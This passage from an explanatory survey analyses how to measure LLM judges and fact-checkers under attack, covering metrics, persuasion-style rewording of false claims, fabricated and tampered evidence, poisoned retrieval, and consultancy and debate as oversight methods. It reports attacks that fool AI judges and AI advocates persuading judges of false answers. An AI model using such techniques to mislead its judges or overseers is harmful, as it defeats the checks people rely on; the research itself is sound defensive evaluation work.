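| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
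| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Suppose a developer wants to compare a chatbot that breaks the rules in 10% of its responses with one that breaks them in 20%. Judge A would report about 20.6% and 26.8%, a difference of 6.1 points before rounding. Judge B would report 12.4% and 17.3%, a difference of 4.9 points. Judge A preserves more of the difference, although Judge B's figures are closer to the true rates. J therefore helps in choosing a judge to compare models, but someone who needs the true rates has to correct the reported figures for the judge's errors.

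A larger measured difference isn't always easier to detect, because false alarms add random variation. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 20% takes about 9% fewer responses with Judge A than with Judge B. If the true rates are 1% and 3%, it takes about 8% fewer with Judge B, because Judge B raises fewer false alarms. J is a good guide to which judge needs fewer responses, but it isn't always right.

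Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios, each with three judges and five models. They drew each judge's true-positive and false-positive rates at random from 0 to 1, and each model's share of violations from 1% to 50%. The best judge in a scenario was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order, based on the violation rates it measured. They then scored the judges with each metric on a separate labelled set. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best judge in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy, 61.7% for F1 and about a third for a random choice.

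Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy also led to smaller mistakes. On average, the chosen judge put 3.3 percentage points fewer pairs in the right order than the best judge did, compared with 6.7 points when the judge was chosen by accuracy. The gap grew when violations were rare in the labelled set. The paper's main text gives sample sizes of 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, but its appendix gives 2,000 of each.

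The percentages depend heavily on how the judges were simulated. Because both rates are random, half of the judges are worse than guessing, and few developers would consider using them. Real candidates are probably more alike, which would make the best one harder to identify by any metric. The simulation also gives each judge the same error rates on all five models, assumes that every gold label is right, and includes no attacks. It supports balanced accuracy as a default for comparing models, but it doesn't show how often the metric would find the best judge in practice.

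### When one kind of error costs more

An operator can weight misses and false alarms by the harm each does, then choose the judge with the lowest total. In the test with 83 violations, Judge A misses 20 and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B misses 36 and raises 69. Judge A has 16 fewer misses but 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

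Accuracy gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which favours Judge B. Balanced accuracy gives one miss as much weight as 11 false alarms on this test, because there are 11 times as many acceptable items as violations. That may be too little weight on misses for a filter that screens for instructions on making weapons, and too much for one that suspends customers' accounts.

In another example from Collot and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 items are positive. One judge correctly flags 50 of them but also wrongly flags 20 negative items. The other correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags none. The first judge has slightly higher balanced accuracy, 0.61 against 0.60. But if every flag triggers an automatic penalty, an operator may reasonably prefer the second judge because it has no false alarms.

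*ESR Essentials* strongly recommends F1 over accuracy when the positive class matters most and makes up less than 40% of cases. Variants of F1 can weight one kind of error more heavily. *Machine learning to predict bacteriologic confirmation of Mycobacterium tuberculosis in infants* uses F2 where missed cases matter more and F0.5 where false alarms do. F2 counts a missed positive four times as much as a false alarm, and F0.5 counts it a quarter as much. All these metrics change with the proportion of positive cases, so researchers should compare them only between judges tested on the same items.

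### Attack success rate and flip rate

The metrics so far describe a judge at one moment. To measure an attack, researchers can calculate them before and after it, or they can follow individual verdicts. The attack success rate against the judge follows the verdicts that were right to begin with:

attack success rate = correct verdicts that the attack turns wrong ÷ all verdicts that were correct before it

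The metric has two parts. The first is the share of false claims that the judge accepts under attack, out of those it correctly rejects without one. The second is the share of true claims that the judge rejects under attack, out of those it correctly accepts without one.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure the "harmful flip rate". Its judges had to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could run code and inspect files to check. The researchers added a note with the false claim that an expert had already reviewed the work, which overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. A single combined rate would have hidden that, on four of the five datasets, judges were more easily misled into failing good work than into passing bad work, while the opposite was true on the fifth, a set of software repairs.

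The rate leaves out verdicts that were wrong before the attack, since the attack can't turn them wrong. Counting them as successes would attribute the judge's ordinary errors to the attack, and counting them as failures would make the attack look weaker against a worse judge. There is another reason to exclude them in Brown and colleagues' design, where the note always contradicted the judge's original verdict. When that verdict was wrong, the note supported the correct one, so any change was an improvement.

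The attack success rate leaves out claims the judge got wrong before the attack, so it covers different claims for different judges. A judge that accepts almost everything may correctly reject only 5 of 100 false claims. Its attack success rate on false claims then depends on those five, which may be the most obviously false. A poor judge can therefore have a low rate, and readers need the judge's accuracy before the attack to interpret it.

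Some papers define attack success rate differently. Li and colleagues count an attack on a single answer as successful if it raises the judge's score by more than it raises a separate measure of the answer's quality. When the judge compares two answers, they count every failure to choose the reference answer over a poor one as a success, even if the judge would have failed without the attack. In their translation tests, the strongest attack had a success rate of 94.55% by the rule for single answers and 51.06% by the rule for pairs. A judge that chose at random would produce a rate of 50% on pairs, so 51.06% doesn't mean the attack overturned half of the correct verdicts. The term also covers attacks on target models. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers usually count these attacks as successful if the judge flags any of the sampled responses.

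The flip rate is the share of all items on which the verdict changes:

flip rate = changed verdicts ÷ all items

The flip rate requires no gold labels, so it is useful when nobody knows the right answers. Without those labels, though, it measures stability rather than correctness. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each judge's verdicts on noisy text with its own verdicts on the clean version, and notes that a changed verdict doesn't show which of the two was right. If a judge changes ten right verdicts to wrong and ten wrong verdicts to right on 100 claims, its flip rate is 20% but its accuracy hasn't changed.

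The flip rate also includes random variation. When Ghafouri repeated a sample of the judgements, nearly 7% of the verdicts changed. To correct for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, rerun each conversation without the user's objection and subtract the resulting flip rate from the original rate.

### One attack, several results

Suppose a judge assesses 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and an attacker then rewrites all 100 to sound more authoritative without changing their meaning:

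| | Accepted both times | Accepted, then rejected | Rejected, then accepted | Rejected both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80 true claims** | 70 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **20 false claims** | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Before the attack, the judge accepts 72 true claims and 4 false ones. Afterwards it accepts 76 true claims and 12 false ones. The metrics change as follows:

| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
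| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.675 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The attack turns 10 of the 88 correct verdicts wrong, so its success rate is 11%. The rate is 3% for true claims (2 of 72) and 50% for false claims (8 of 16). The flip rate is 16%, which includes 10 corrupting flips and 6 corrective ones.

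A paper could accurately report that the attack lowered F1 by only 0.02, or that it halved J. F1 hardly moves because most of the claims are true and the judge accepts more of them after the attack. Accuracy falls by only 4 points because the six corrective flips offset most of the harmful ones. The attack's 50% success rate on false claims is the most informative figure for a website that wants to keep falsehoods out, but it comes from only 16 claims, so repeating the test could give a noticeably different result. If a paper publishes the full table of changed verdicts with the gold labels, readers can calculate whichever metric suits their purpose.

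### Thresholds set before an attack

When a judge gives scores, all of these metrics depend on the threshold that turns scores into verdicts. Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold that gives the highest J on labelled data kept separate from the test set. If those data contain no attacks, the threshold is fitted to the judge's scores for ordinary claims and may work poorly when an attack shifts the scores.

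In the earlier example with eight claims, raising the threshold undid an attack that added 30 points to every score, but the higher threshold is too strict for unattacked claims. If the old threshold is 25, which gives the highest J on unattacked claims, J is 0.75 without the attack and 0 with it. With a new threshold of 55, J is 0.75 on attacked claims but only 0.5 on unattacked ones. If half of the incoming claims are attacked, J is 0.375 with the old threshold and 0.625 with the new one. Choosing a good threshold therefore requires estimating how common and how strong attacks will be, and an attacker can respond to the new threshold by strengthening the attack.

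The direction of the shift can also depend on the answer format. In *Jagged Judges*, pressure tended to make yes-or-no verdicts stricter and ratings more lenient, so an adjustment that helps one format could harm the other. Huang and Zhang found that pressure shifted yes-or-no answers towards "no", which makes a model more lenient when asked whether an action was wrong and stricter when asked whether it was acceptable. If a judge returns only "yes" or "no", the operator has no threshold to adjust and can only change the question, the instructions or the judge.

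## Attacks on the claim and its evidence

An attacker can try to make an automatic fact-checker accept a false claim by rewording the claim or tampering with the sources the fact-checker reads. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording on thousands of claims, using persuasion techniques common in disinformation, such as slogans, appeals to patriotism and vague language.

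### How the rewording test worked

The claims came from two public collections based on Wikipedia. FEVER contains claims of about 8 tokens, usually with one or two sentences of evidence each. FEVEROUS contains claims of about 25 tokens, and its evidence includes tables and lists. Leite and colleagues left out claims labeled "not enough information". This left test sets of 6,666 claims from FEVER, half of them true, and 7,389 from FEVEROUS, 53% of them true.

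A small open-weight language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewrote every claim once with each technique. One false claim gave the incubation period of the Malaysian plover, a wading bird, as 50 days, while the evidence gave about 30. The rewritten claim called the bird "the species" and replaced the exact number with "approximately one and a half months", which was still false. The fact-checking model rejected the original claim but accepted the rewritten one.

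To test whether the gold labels still held after rewriting, a trained annotator judged 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each of 23 techniques. The annotator saw the evidence but not the original claim, and answered "true", "false" or "not enough information". Leite and colleagues dropped eight techniques for which 80% or fewer of the answers matched the gold label. Appeals to fear had the fewest matches, 2 in 30. Among the 450 claims for the other 15 techniques, 90% kept their label, 8% became unverifiable, and just under 2% switched from true to false or the reverse. The estimates for single techniques are rough. For example, two of the 30 vaguely worded claims were unverifiable, which is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 21%.

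The judges were RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier from 2019, and two small chat models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Leite and colleagues trained each one on FEVER and FEVEROUS, once with the claim alone and once with the correct evidence added. Most of the results therefore describe small classifiers trained for one task, and frontier language models that follow written instructions may behave differently.

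### Accuracy and AUROC after rewording

The table shows accuracy for the judges that received the correct evidence, with AUROC in brackets. The "random technique" column covers all 15 versions of every claim. For the last column, an attacker tried all 15 versions of each claim and kept the one that moved the judge furthest towards the wrong verdict.

| Judge and claims | Original | Plain paraphrase | Random technique | Worst technique per claim |
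|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 0.943 (0.979) | 0.912 (0.953) | 0.764 (0.862) | 0.164 (0.029) |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 0.894 (0.964) | 0.882 (0.954) | 0.726 (0.870) | 0.250 (0.129) |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVER | 0.903 (0.959) | 0.867 (0.925) | 0.761 (0.846) | 0.127 (0.065) |
| Llama-3-8B, FEVEROUS | 0.850 (0.930) | 0.838 (0.922) | 0.765 (0.869) | 0.354 (0.349) |
| Mistral-7B, FEVER | 0.914 (0.957) | 0.876 (0.928) | 0.760 (0.835) | 0.150 (0.049) |
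| Mistral-7B, FEVEROUS | 0.886 (0.953) | 0.881 (0.948) | 0.765 (0.862) | 0.216 (0.120) |

The same model wrote the paraphrases and the persuasive versions, so the table separates the effect of persuasion from that of rewriting in general. Neutral paraphrasing lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER by 3 points, while a randomly chosen persuasion technique lowered it by 18. Replacing words with synonyms, the most damaging of the six simpler attacks in this setting, lowered it by 10.

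AUROC fell less than accuracy under the random technique, from 0.979 to 0.862 for RoBERTa on FEVER. Accuracy probably fell partly because scores shifted and left many true claims below the judge's threshold, so a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy. Pooling the 15 techniques may also have lowered the AUROC.

The worst-case AUROCs are all below 0.5 because the attacker chose the lowest-scoring version of each true claim and the highest-scoring version of each false one. Few real attackers would want to do both. Someone spreading falsehoods usually controls only the false claims, and the paper reports no AUROC for separating reworded false claims from unchanged true ones.

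Leite and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B with no training on the two collections, only a written instruction to answer "true" or "false". This setup is the closest in their study to an ordinary language-model judge. When the model was given evidence, its accuracy on FEVER fell from 0.893 to 0.771 with a random technique and to 0.153 with the worst one. On FEVEROUS it fell from 0.782 to 0.691 and to 0.146. So the weakness doesn't depend on special training. The study doesn't show whether much larger judges share it, or how much more damage a stronger rewriting model could do.

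### False claims accepted and true claims rejected

Overall accuracy combines errors on false claims with errors on true claims, and evidence affects the two in opposite ways. The next table gives RoBERTa's attack success rate (the share of initially correct verdicts that the rewording overturned) separately for false and true claims.

| | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, with evidence |
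|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False claims accepted, random technique** | 31% | 7% | 32% | 4% |
| **False claims accepted, worst technique** | 99.6% | 75.9% | 99.7% | 43.4% |
| **True claims rejected, random technique** | 22% | 39% | 30% | 45% |
| **True claims rejected, worst technique** | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Evidence lets the judge compare a claim with a source instead of relying only on the claim's wording and facts learned in training. A reworded falsehood usually still conflicts with the source, but a reworded truth may no longer resemble it closely enough for the judge to recognise the match. Because the judge has only two possible answers, it is likely to label a claim "false" when it can't match the claim to the evidence. A website using such a judge would let few reworded falsehoods through but would also flag many accurate posts that sound like slogans.

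Some of those rejections may be reasonable, because a vague claim can be impossible to confirm. The annotator judged 37 of the 450 claims unverifiable. If half of the 450 were originally true and all 37 came from that half, 16% of the true claims would have become unverifiable. That is still well below the 39% that the judge rejected on FEVER.

However, the annotator followed a lenient rule of judging the central fact and ignoring the rhetoric. One reworded claim was that everyone was celebrating a chart success by the musician Drake. Even if the chart success were real, a strict reader could reject the claim because nothing in the evidence shows that everyone was celebrating. RoBERTa received no instruction on how strict to be. The two chat models were told to focus on the core fact, but their accuracy on reworded FEVER claims was almost the same as RoBERTa's.

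Allowing "not enough information" as a third verdict would give judges a better answer for vague claims, but *Cherry-pick Override* reports that language-model judges use such verdicts too rarely even when their instructions permit them.

Rewording can also keep the judge from receiving the right evidence. On FEVER, vague wording reduced the share of needed Wikipedia pages that appeared in the top five search results by 53 percentage points for a keyword search and 42 points for a search based on meaning. Leite and colleagues tested search and judging separately, so the share of false claims accepted in a complete system could be closer to the 31% for judges without evidence than to the 7% for judges with it.

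### One try or fifteen

RoBERTa accepted 7% of reworded false FEVER claims on average but 75.9% when the attacker could choose the best version of each. Most of this difference comes from the number of tries. If every try has the same chance p of success, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

success over k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 7%, this gives:

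| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 15 | 66% |
| 50 | 97% |

In practice, some techniques worked better than others. When RoBERTa was given evidence on FEVER, vague wording fooled it on 38% of the false claims and repetition on 25%, while eight of the 15 techniques each worked less than 5% of the time. Multiplying the chances that each technique fails (0.62 × 0.75 × 0.93 and so on for all 15) gives 0.26, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 74%, close to the 75.9% that Leite and colleagues observed.

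The calculation assumes that the techniques succeed independently of one another, which may not be true. If every technique fooled the judge on the same claims, 15 tries would succeed no more often than vague wording alone, at 38%. On FEVEROUS, the calculation gives 57% but the observed rate was 43.4%, which suggests that several techniques often worked on the same claims. The close match on FEVER may also be partly luck. RoBERTa's worst-case accuracy of 0.164 implies that the attacker succeeded on at most about 67% of false claims, unless the judge rejected all 15 versions of many false claims that it had accepted in their original wording.

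For true claims, a 39% chance of success per try gives a 99.9% chance of at least one success in 15 tries, so the observed 100% is unsurprising. The number of tries also affects the comparison with plain paraphrase, which got only one try per claim. If each paraphrase overturned 3% of correct verdicts independently, 15 paraphrases would overturn 37% of them. The accuracy of 0.164 should therefore be compared with accuracy on the worst of 15 paraphrases of each claim, which the paper doesn't report.

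Trying more rewrites of a claim also raises the chance that the original label is wrong for at least one of them. In the human check of a random sample of rewrites, the original label no longer held for about 10%. If such failures were independent, 79% of claims would have at least one among their 15 rewrites. The worst-case attacker keeps the rewrite that misleads the judge most, which may often be one of these failures. The worst-case figures therefore need a human check of the rewrites the attacker chose.

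How many tries an attacker gets depends on the situation. The worst-case attacker in this study saw the judge's probability for every version of a false claim. Someone who posted all 15 versions would get at least one accepted just as often, without seeing any probabilities. Someone with a single try who knew that vague wording works best would succeed 38% of the time. For the same judge and the same rewritten claims, the success rate can therefore be 7%, 38% or 76%, depending on what the attacker knows and how many tries they get. An average-case figure from one paper can't be compared with a worst-case figure from another unless both papers state the number of tries. The same problem arises with attacks on target models, where an attacker may sample many responses to each request.

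An attacker who studied the failures could write a version that works better than any of the 15 prepared ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its test of a defence against contaminated evidence. The attacker in that test wrote the misleading text without knowing about the defence, which the paper calls the easier setting.

### Small edits that reverse the answer

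A judge that ignored small changes in wording would do well on a test where the edits never change the right answer, but it would fail when an edit changes the answer by adding "not". In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) tested both cases on groundedness evaluators, which judge whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. They applied 11 types of edit to 20 claims from FEVER 2.0, a collection of difficult adversarial claims, and corrected the results by hand. The test contains 200 edited claims because not every type of edit fitted every claim.

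Some edits added a detail, such as "according to industry insiders", that was meant to leave the right answer unchanged, and others were meant to reverse it. Without extra training, GPT-4o was right on 90% of the claims with an added topic, 65% of those with an added "not", 60% of those with a word such as "hardly", and 50% of those where added doubt was supposed to reverse the answer. Each group has only 17 to 20 claims, so one verdict changes a result by 5 or 6 percentage points.

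The labels for added doubt are also debatable. One edited claim says that the general public doubts that a screenwriter was born in 1864. Dhole and colleagues treat this as reversing the original claim about the birth date, but it is a claim about public opinion, which a biography can neither support nor refute.

GPT-4o-mini was right on 77% of the test without extra training, 79% after training on ordinary FEVER 2.0 claims, and 86% after training that also included edited claims. Those edits were of the same kinds as the ones in the test, so the gain may be smaller against other kinds of attack.

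The study also shows why test labels should be checked by hand, since wrong labels can make a judge look easier to fool than it is. Dhole and colleagues first used GPT-4o to confirm that each edit had the intended effect on the label. Human annotators agreed with 23 of 24 labels that were supposed to stay the same but only 13 of 33 that were supposed to flip. As a judge, GPT-4o averaged 0.754 across the kinds of edit in the hand-corrected test and 0.556 in an automatically labelled set from the same source. The two sets contain different claims, so wrong labels may not explain the whole gap.

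### Fabricated evidence

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges false claims with fabricated evidence, whereas the tests above used genuine evidence. GPT-4.1 generated 4,800 false claims from real news articles, at three levels of subtlety, and wrote three pieces of supporting evidence for each. It then revised the evidence over several rounds to make it more credible. Judges rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or lower counted as a correct rejection. The table shows accuracy on the subtlest claims.

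| Judge | No evidence | First draft | One revision | Three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.953 | 0.990 | 0.388 | 0.256 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.959 | 0.861 | 0.259 | 0.168 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.901 | 0.926 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 0.955 | 0.944 | 0.434 | 0.294 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.695 | 0.550 |

The first drafts of the fabricated evidence resembled casual social media comments and made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. Testing only those drafts would have missed the harm that the revised versions caused. With the revised evidence, GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller Llama3-8B, and Qwen-turbo did worse with reasoning than without. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models put too much weight on whether evidence is coherent and too little on whether it is true.

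It is less clear that the judges made an avoidable mistake. Two misinformation experts rated 200 pieces of the evidence and found 89.5% at least moderately credible. The judges were instructed to give their belief based on the evidence provided, and all the evidence for each claim pointed the same way. It may be reasonable for a judge that can't look anything up to accept a plausible news item supported by three credible reports. The result still suggests that relying on such a judge to screen news is risky.

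The dataset contains no true claims, so nobody can calculate an AUROC from it. GPT-5's average belief in the subtlest false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91 after three revisions. Readers don't know its average belief in true claims with genuine evidence, so they can't tell whether a higher threshold would solve the problem.

The test of the paper's proposed defence also included no true claims. In this defence, a second model adds a warning about the intent behind each piece of evidence. With warnings from GPT-4.1, GPT-5's average belief fell from 3.91 to 2.81. But the second model is instructed to warn about evidence that implies the claim is true, which honest evidence for a true claim also does. The test therefore can't rule out that the defence might make judges doubt true claims as well as false ones.

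Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, covered both sides by asking models whether medical treatments work, with some treatments effective and others not. The models received either no document or one web page that experts had marked as helpful or harmful. Another model then classified the position that each answer took. On 27 neutrally worded questions from a 2021 collection, the results were:

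| Model | No document | Helpful document | Harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% |

The three models differ by up to 18 points without a document but by only about 1 point with a helpful one, so a test that used only honest evidence would hide most of the difference between them. The figures for harmful documents come from 175 pages, each tested separately. For GPT-5, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 36.0% to 50.9%, which is about as wide as it would be if the 175 results were independent. Because the pages cover only 27 questions, the real uncertainty is probably greater.

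Documents written specifically to mislead lowered accuracy more than the harmful web pages did. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes this work, reports that documents a model generated from scratch could reduce the share of correct answers to near zero.

Tampering with existing evidence can have a similar effect. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, altered the evidence for 190 claims in each of four languages. Misleading edits cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in English from 80.00% to 16.84%. Shah also had a separate language model grade the fact-checkers' reasoning. Those grades fell more slowly than accuracy, so someone who monitored only the grades would have underestimated the damage.

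### Conflicting evidence

A search often returns both honest and misleading documents. Amirshahi found that a single helpful document among adversarial ones substantially improved the models' answers. An attacker may therefore have to keep honest sources out of the results as well as add false ones.

In a second study in the thesis, five models verified explicit claims, some about COVID-19 and others from a collection of news rumours. The models frequently reversed their verdicts when the evidence supported the opposite verdict. They also struggled to keep a stable verdict when two documents disagreed, and the order of the documents affected the result. As with altered reference answers, reversing a verdict is correct if the judge only has to say what the document supports, but it can be an error if the judge has to say whether the claim is true.

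Models rarely report contradictions in the evidence they are given. Kurfali and Östling, in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, placed three mutually exclusive answers in long documents and varied their position and how often each appeared. The models almost always chose one answer without expressing uncertainty. They also favoured answers that appeared more than once, which would help an attacker who published the same falsehood on several pages.

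The proportion of misleading documents is therefore as important to report as the number of tries. *GPE* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps each claim and its gold label fixed while increasing the share of poisoned documents, so that researchers can plot how accuracy declines. An operator can then see how large a share a judge can tolerate, whereas a single accuracy figure applies only to the share the researchers chose.

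## Arguments made to the judge before it decides

An advocate can answer a judge's questions and reply to objections, which a misleading document can't do. Researchers study advocates in two set-ups, consultancy and debate, which were developed to test whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model. In both, an advocate may argue for a false claim, so the results also show how well judges tell true claims from false ones when an advocate is trying to persuade them.

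### How consultancy and debate work

In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. In debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's case. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces consultancy to experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2023. Many of the human judges' errors in those experiments arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, with no opponent there to point out what was missing.

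Researchers usually assign the consultant the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the other half, without telling the judge which. A judge that always accepts or always rejects the consultant's answer is then right 50% of the time. Accuracy in this design equals balanced accuracy for the claim "this consultant's answer is correct".

When consultants choose their own answers, a judge's accuracy can look much better even if the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a consultant is right on 90 of 100 questions, and the judge accepts 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The judge accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 74%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that when consultants chose their own side, judges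 were equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### Information hidden from the judge

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known early results. Judges chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories that only the advocates could see. Advocates could quote from the story, and a tool marked the quotations that really appeared in it. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

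| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. This raised the judges' accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy, where the extra versions helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. An attacker who can choose among several attempts does more damage, as was also true with reworded claims.

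Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks, and in most of them the judge could see everything the advocates saw. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but on those where the judge had full information, it did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. Much of the gain on the stories therefore probably came from the quotations, which gave the judge evidence it would otherwise have lacked.

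### Human and model judges on the same statements

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, written for the study on 10 scientific and technological topics, and did not hide a source from them. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. In debate, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In consultancy, it argued one side and answered the judge's questions.

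Judges chose a statement before the arguments and again after them. The last two columns show how many initially correct choices became wrong and how many initially wrong choices became correct. The model judges in this table were not assigned any beliefs.

| Judge and set-up | Before | After | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
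| Humans, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 22 of 162 | 7 of 30 |

The improvement among humans after debate was statistically significant (p = .028). Before hearing any arguments, the debate group scored 10 points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may be a recovery from a start that was low by chance. That can't easily explain the whole gain, because after debate people corrected 35% of their wrong choices and abandoned only 11% of their correct ones. Even so, 53 correct choices out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

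Consultancy changed the judges' choices more often but didn't improve accuracy. It overturned 44% of the correct choices and corrected 41% of the wrong ones. The judges' average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, so confidence was a misleading guide to which of these verdicts to trust.

The results for models are mixed. In debate, GPT-5.2's gain was just significant (p = .044), but Claude Sonnet 4's loss was not (p = .068). Claude Sonnet 4's similar loss in consultancy was significant (p = .041). Three other commercial models changed by −1.5 to +3.0 points in debate, none significantly. Most pairs contributed two verdicts per model, one for each order of the arguments. Those verdicts are probably related, so the p-values for models may be somewhat too low.

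Three small open-weight models lost accuracy in debate. Google's Gemma 3 4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. But it was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second, so much of its failure came from favouring the first argument. Always putting the true side first would have hidden this bias, while always putting it second would have made the false arguments look far more persuasive than they were.

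### Starting beliefs

Carro and colleagues wanted about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so they could measure changes of belief in both directions. Human participants first chose between two general statements, such as that someone had or had not developed reliable supersonic aircraft. Where one belief was too common, the researchers randomly removed some of the participants who held it. Each remaining participant then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence before seeing any arguments.

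Few models hold such false beliefs, so the researchers assigned the judge a true or false belief about the topic in its instructions and told it to respond "authentically from this perspective". For the open-weight models, they also tried adding a personal background or altering the model's internal activity. The results in the table above come from a separate condition in which they simply asked the models which statement was correct.

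The human baseline was lower than the model baseline for several reasons. The researchers chose topics that few people know well, wrote plausible false statements, forbade participants from looking anything up, and balanced the sample so that about half held a false general belief. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data. A model judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points, while the human debate group could have gained almost 59.

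Comparing the share of wrong choices that each judge corrected after debate reduces this problem. GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its wrong choices, compared with 35% for humans, and abandoned only 1% of its correct ones. By this measure it used debate at least as well as the humans did, although its initial errors may have been of a different kind. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 18% of its wrong choices and abandoned 10% of its correct ones.

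Assigning beliefs brought the models' average close to the human one, but that 50% average combined very different results for judges given true and false beliefs. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when assigned a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when assigned a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% when assigned a false belief.

It is hard to tell how much of this is persuasion and how much is obedience. The instructions for the final decision required judges to rely on their earlier belief and the arguments, not on general knowledge, though they could revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges may find these instructions contradictory. A judge that kept its assigned false belief may have been playing its role, and telling a judge that knows the subject to set general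 knowledge aside could itself lower its accuracy.

### Contested claims, judged one at a time

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked judges whether individual claims about COVID-19 were true or false. Earlier researchers had checked the 121 claims, such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness", against scientific papers. Half of the 68 human participants held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued every side and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

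Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. The average for consultancy suggests that it made little difference, but dividing the sessions by what the consultant argued gives another picture:

| Judge's first verdict | Consultant's position | Sessions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Correct | 83 | 74.7% |
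| Correct | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Across all sessions, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was correct and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. These effects almost cancelled out, so the overall change of −1.4 points is a poor measure of how much pressure a consultant can exert.

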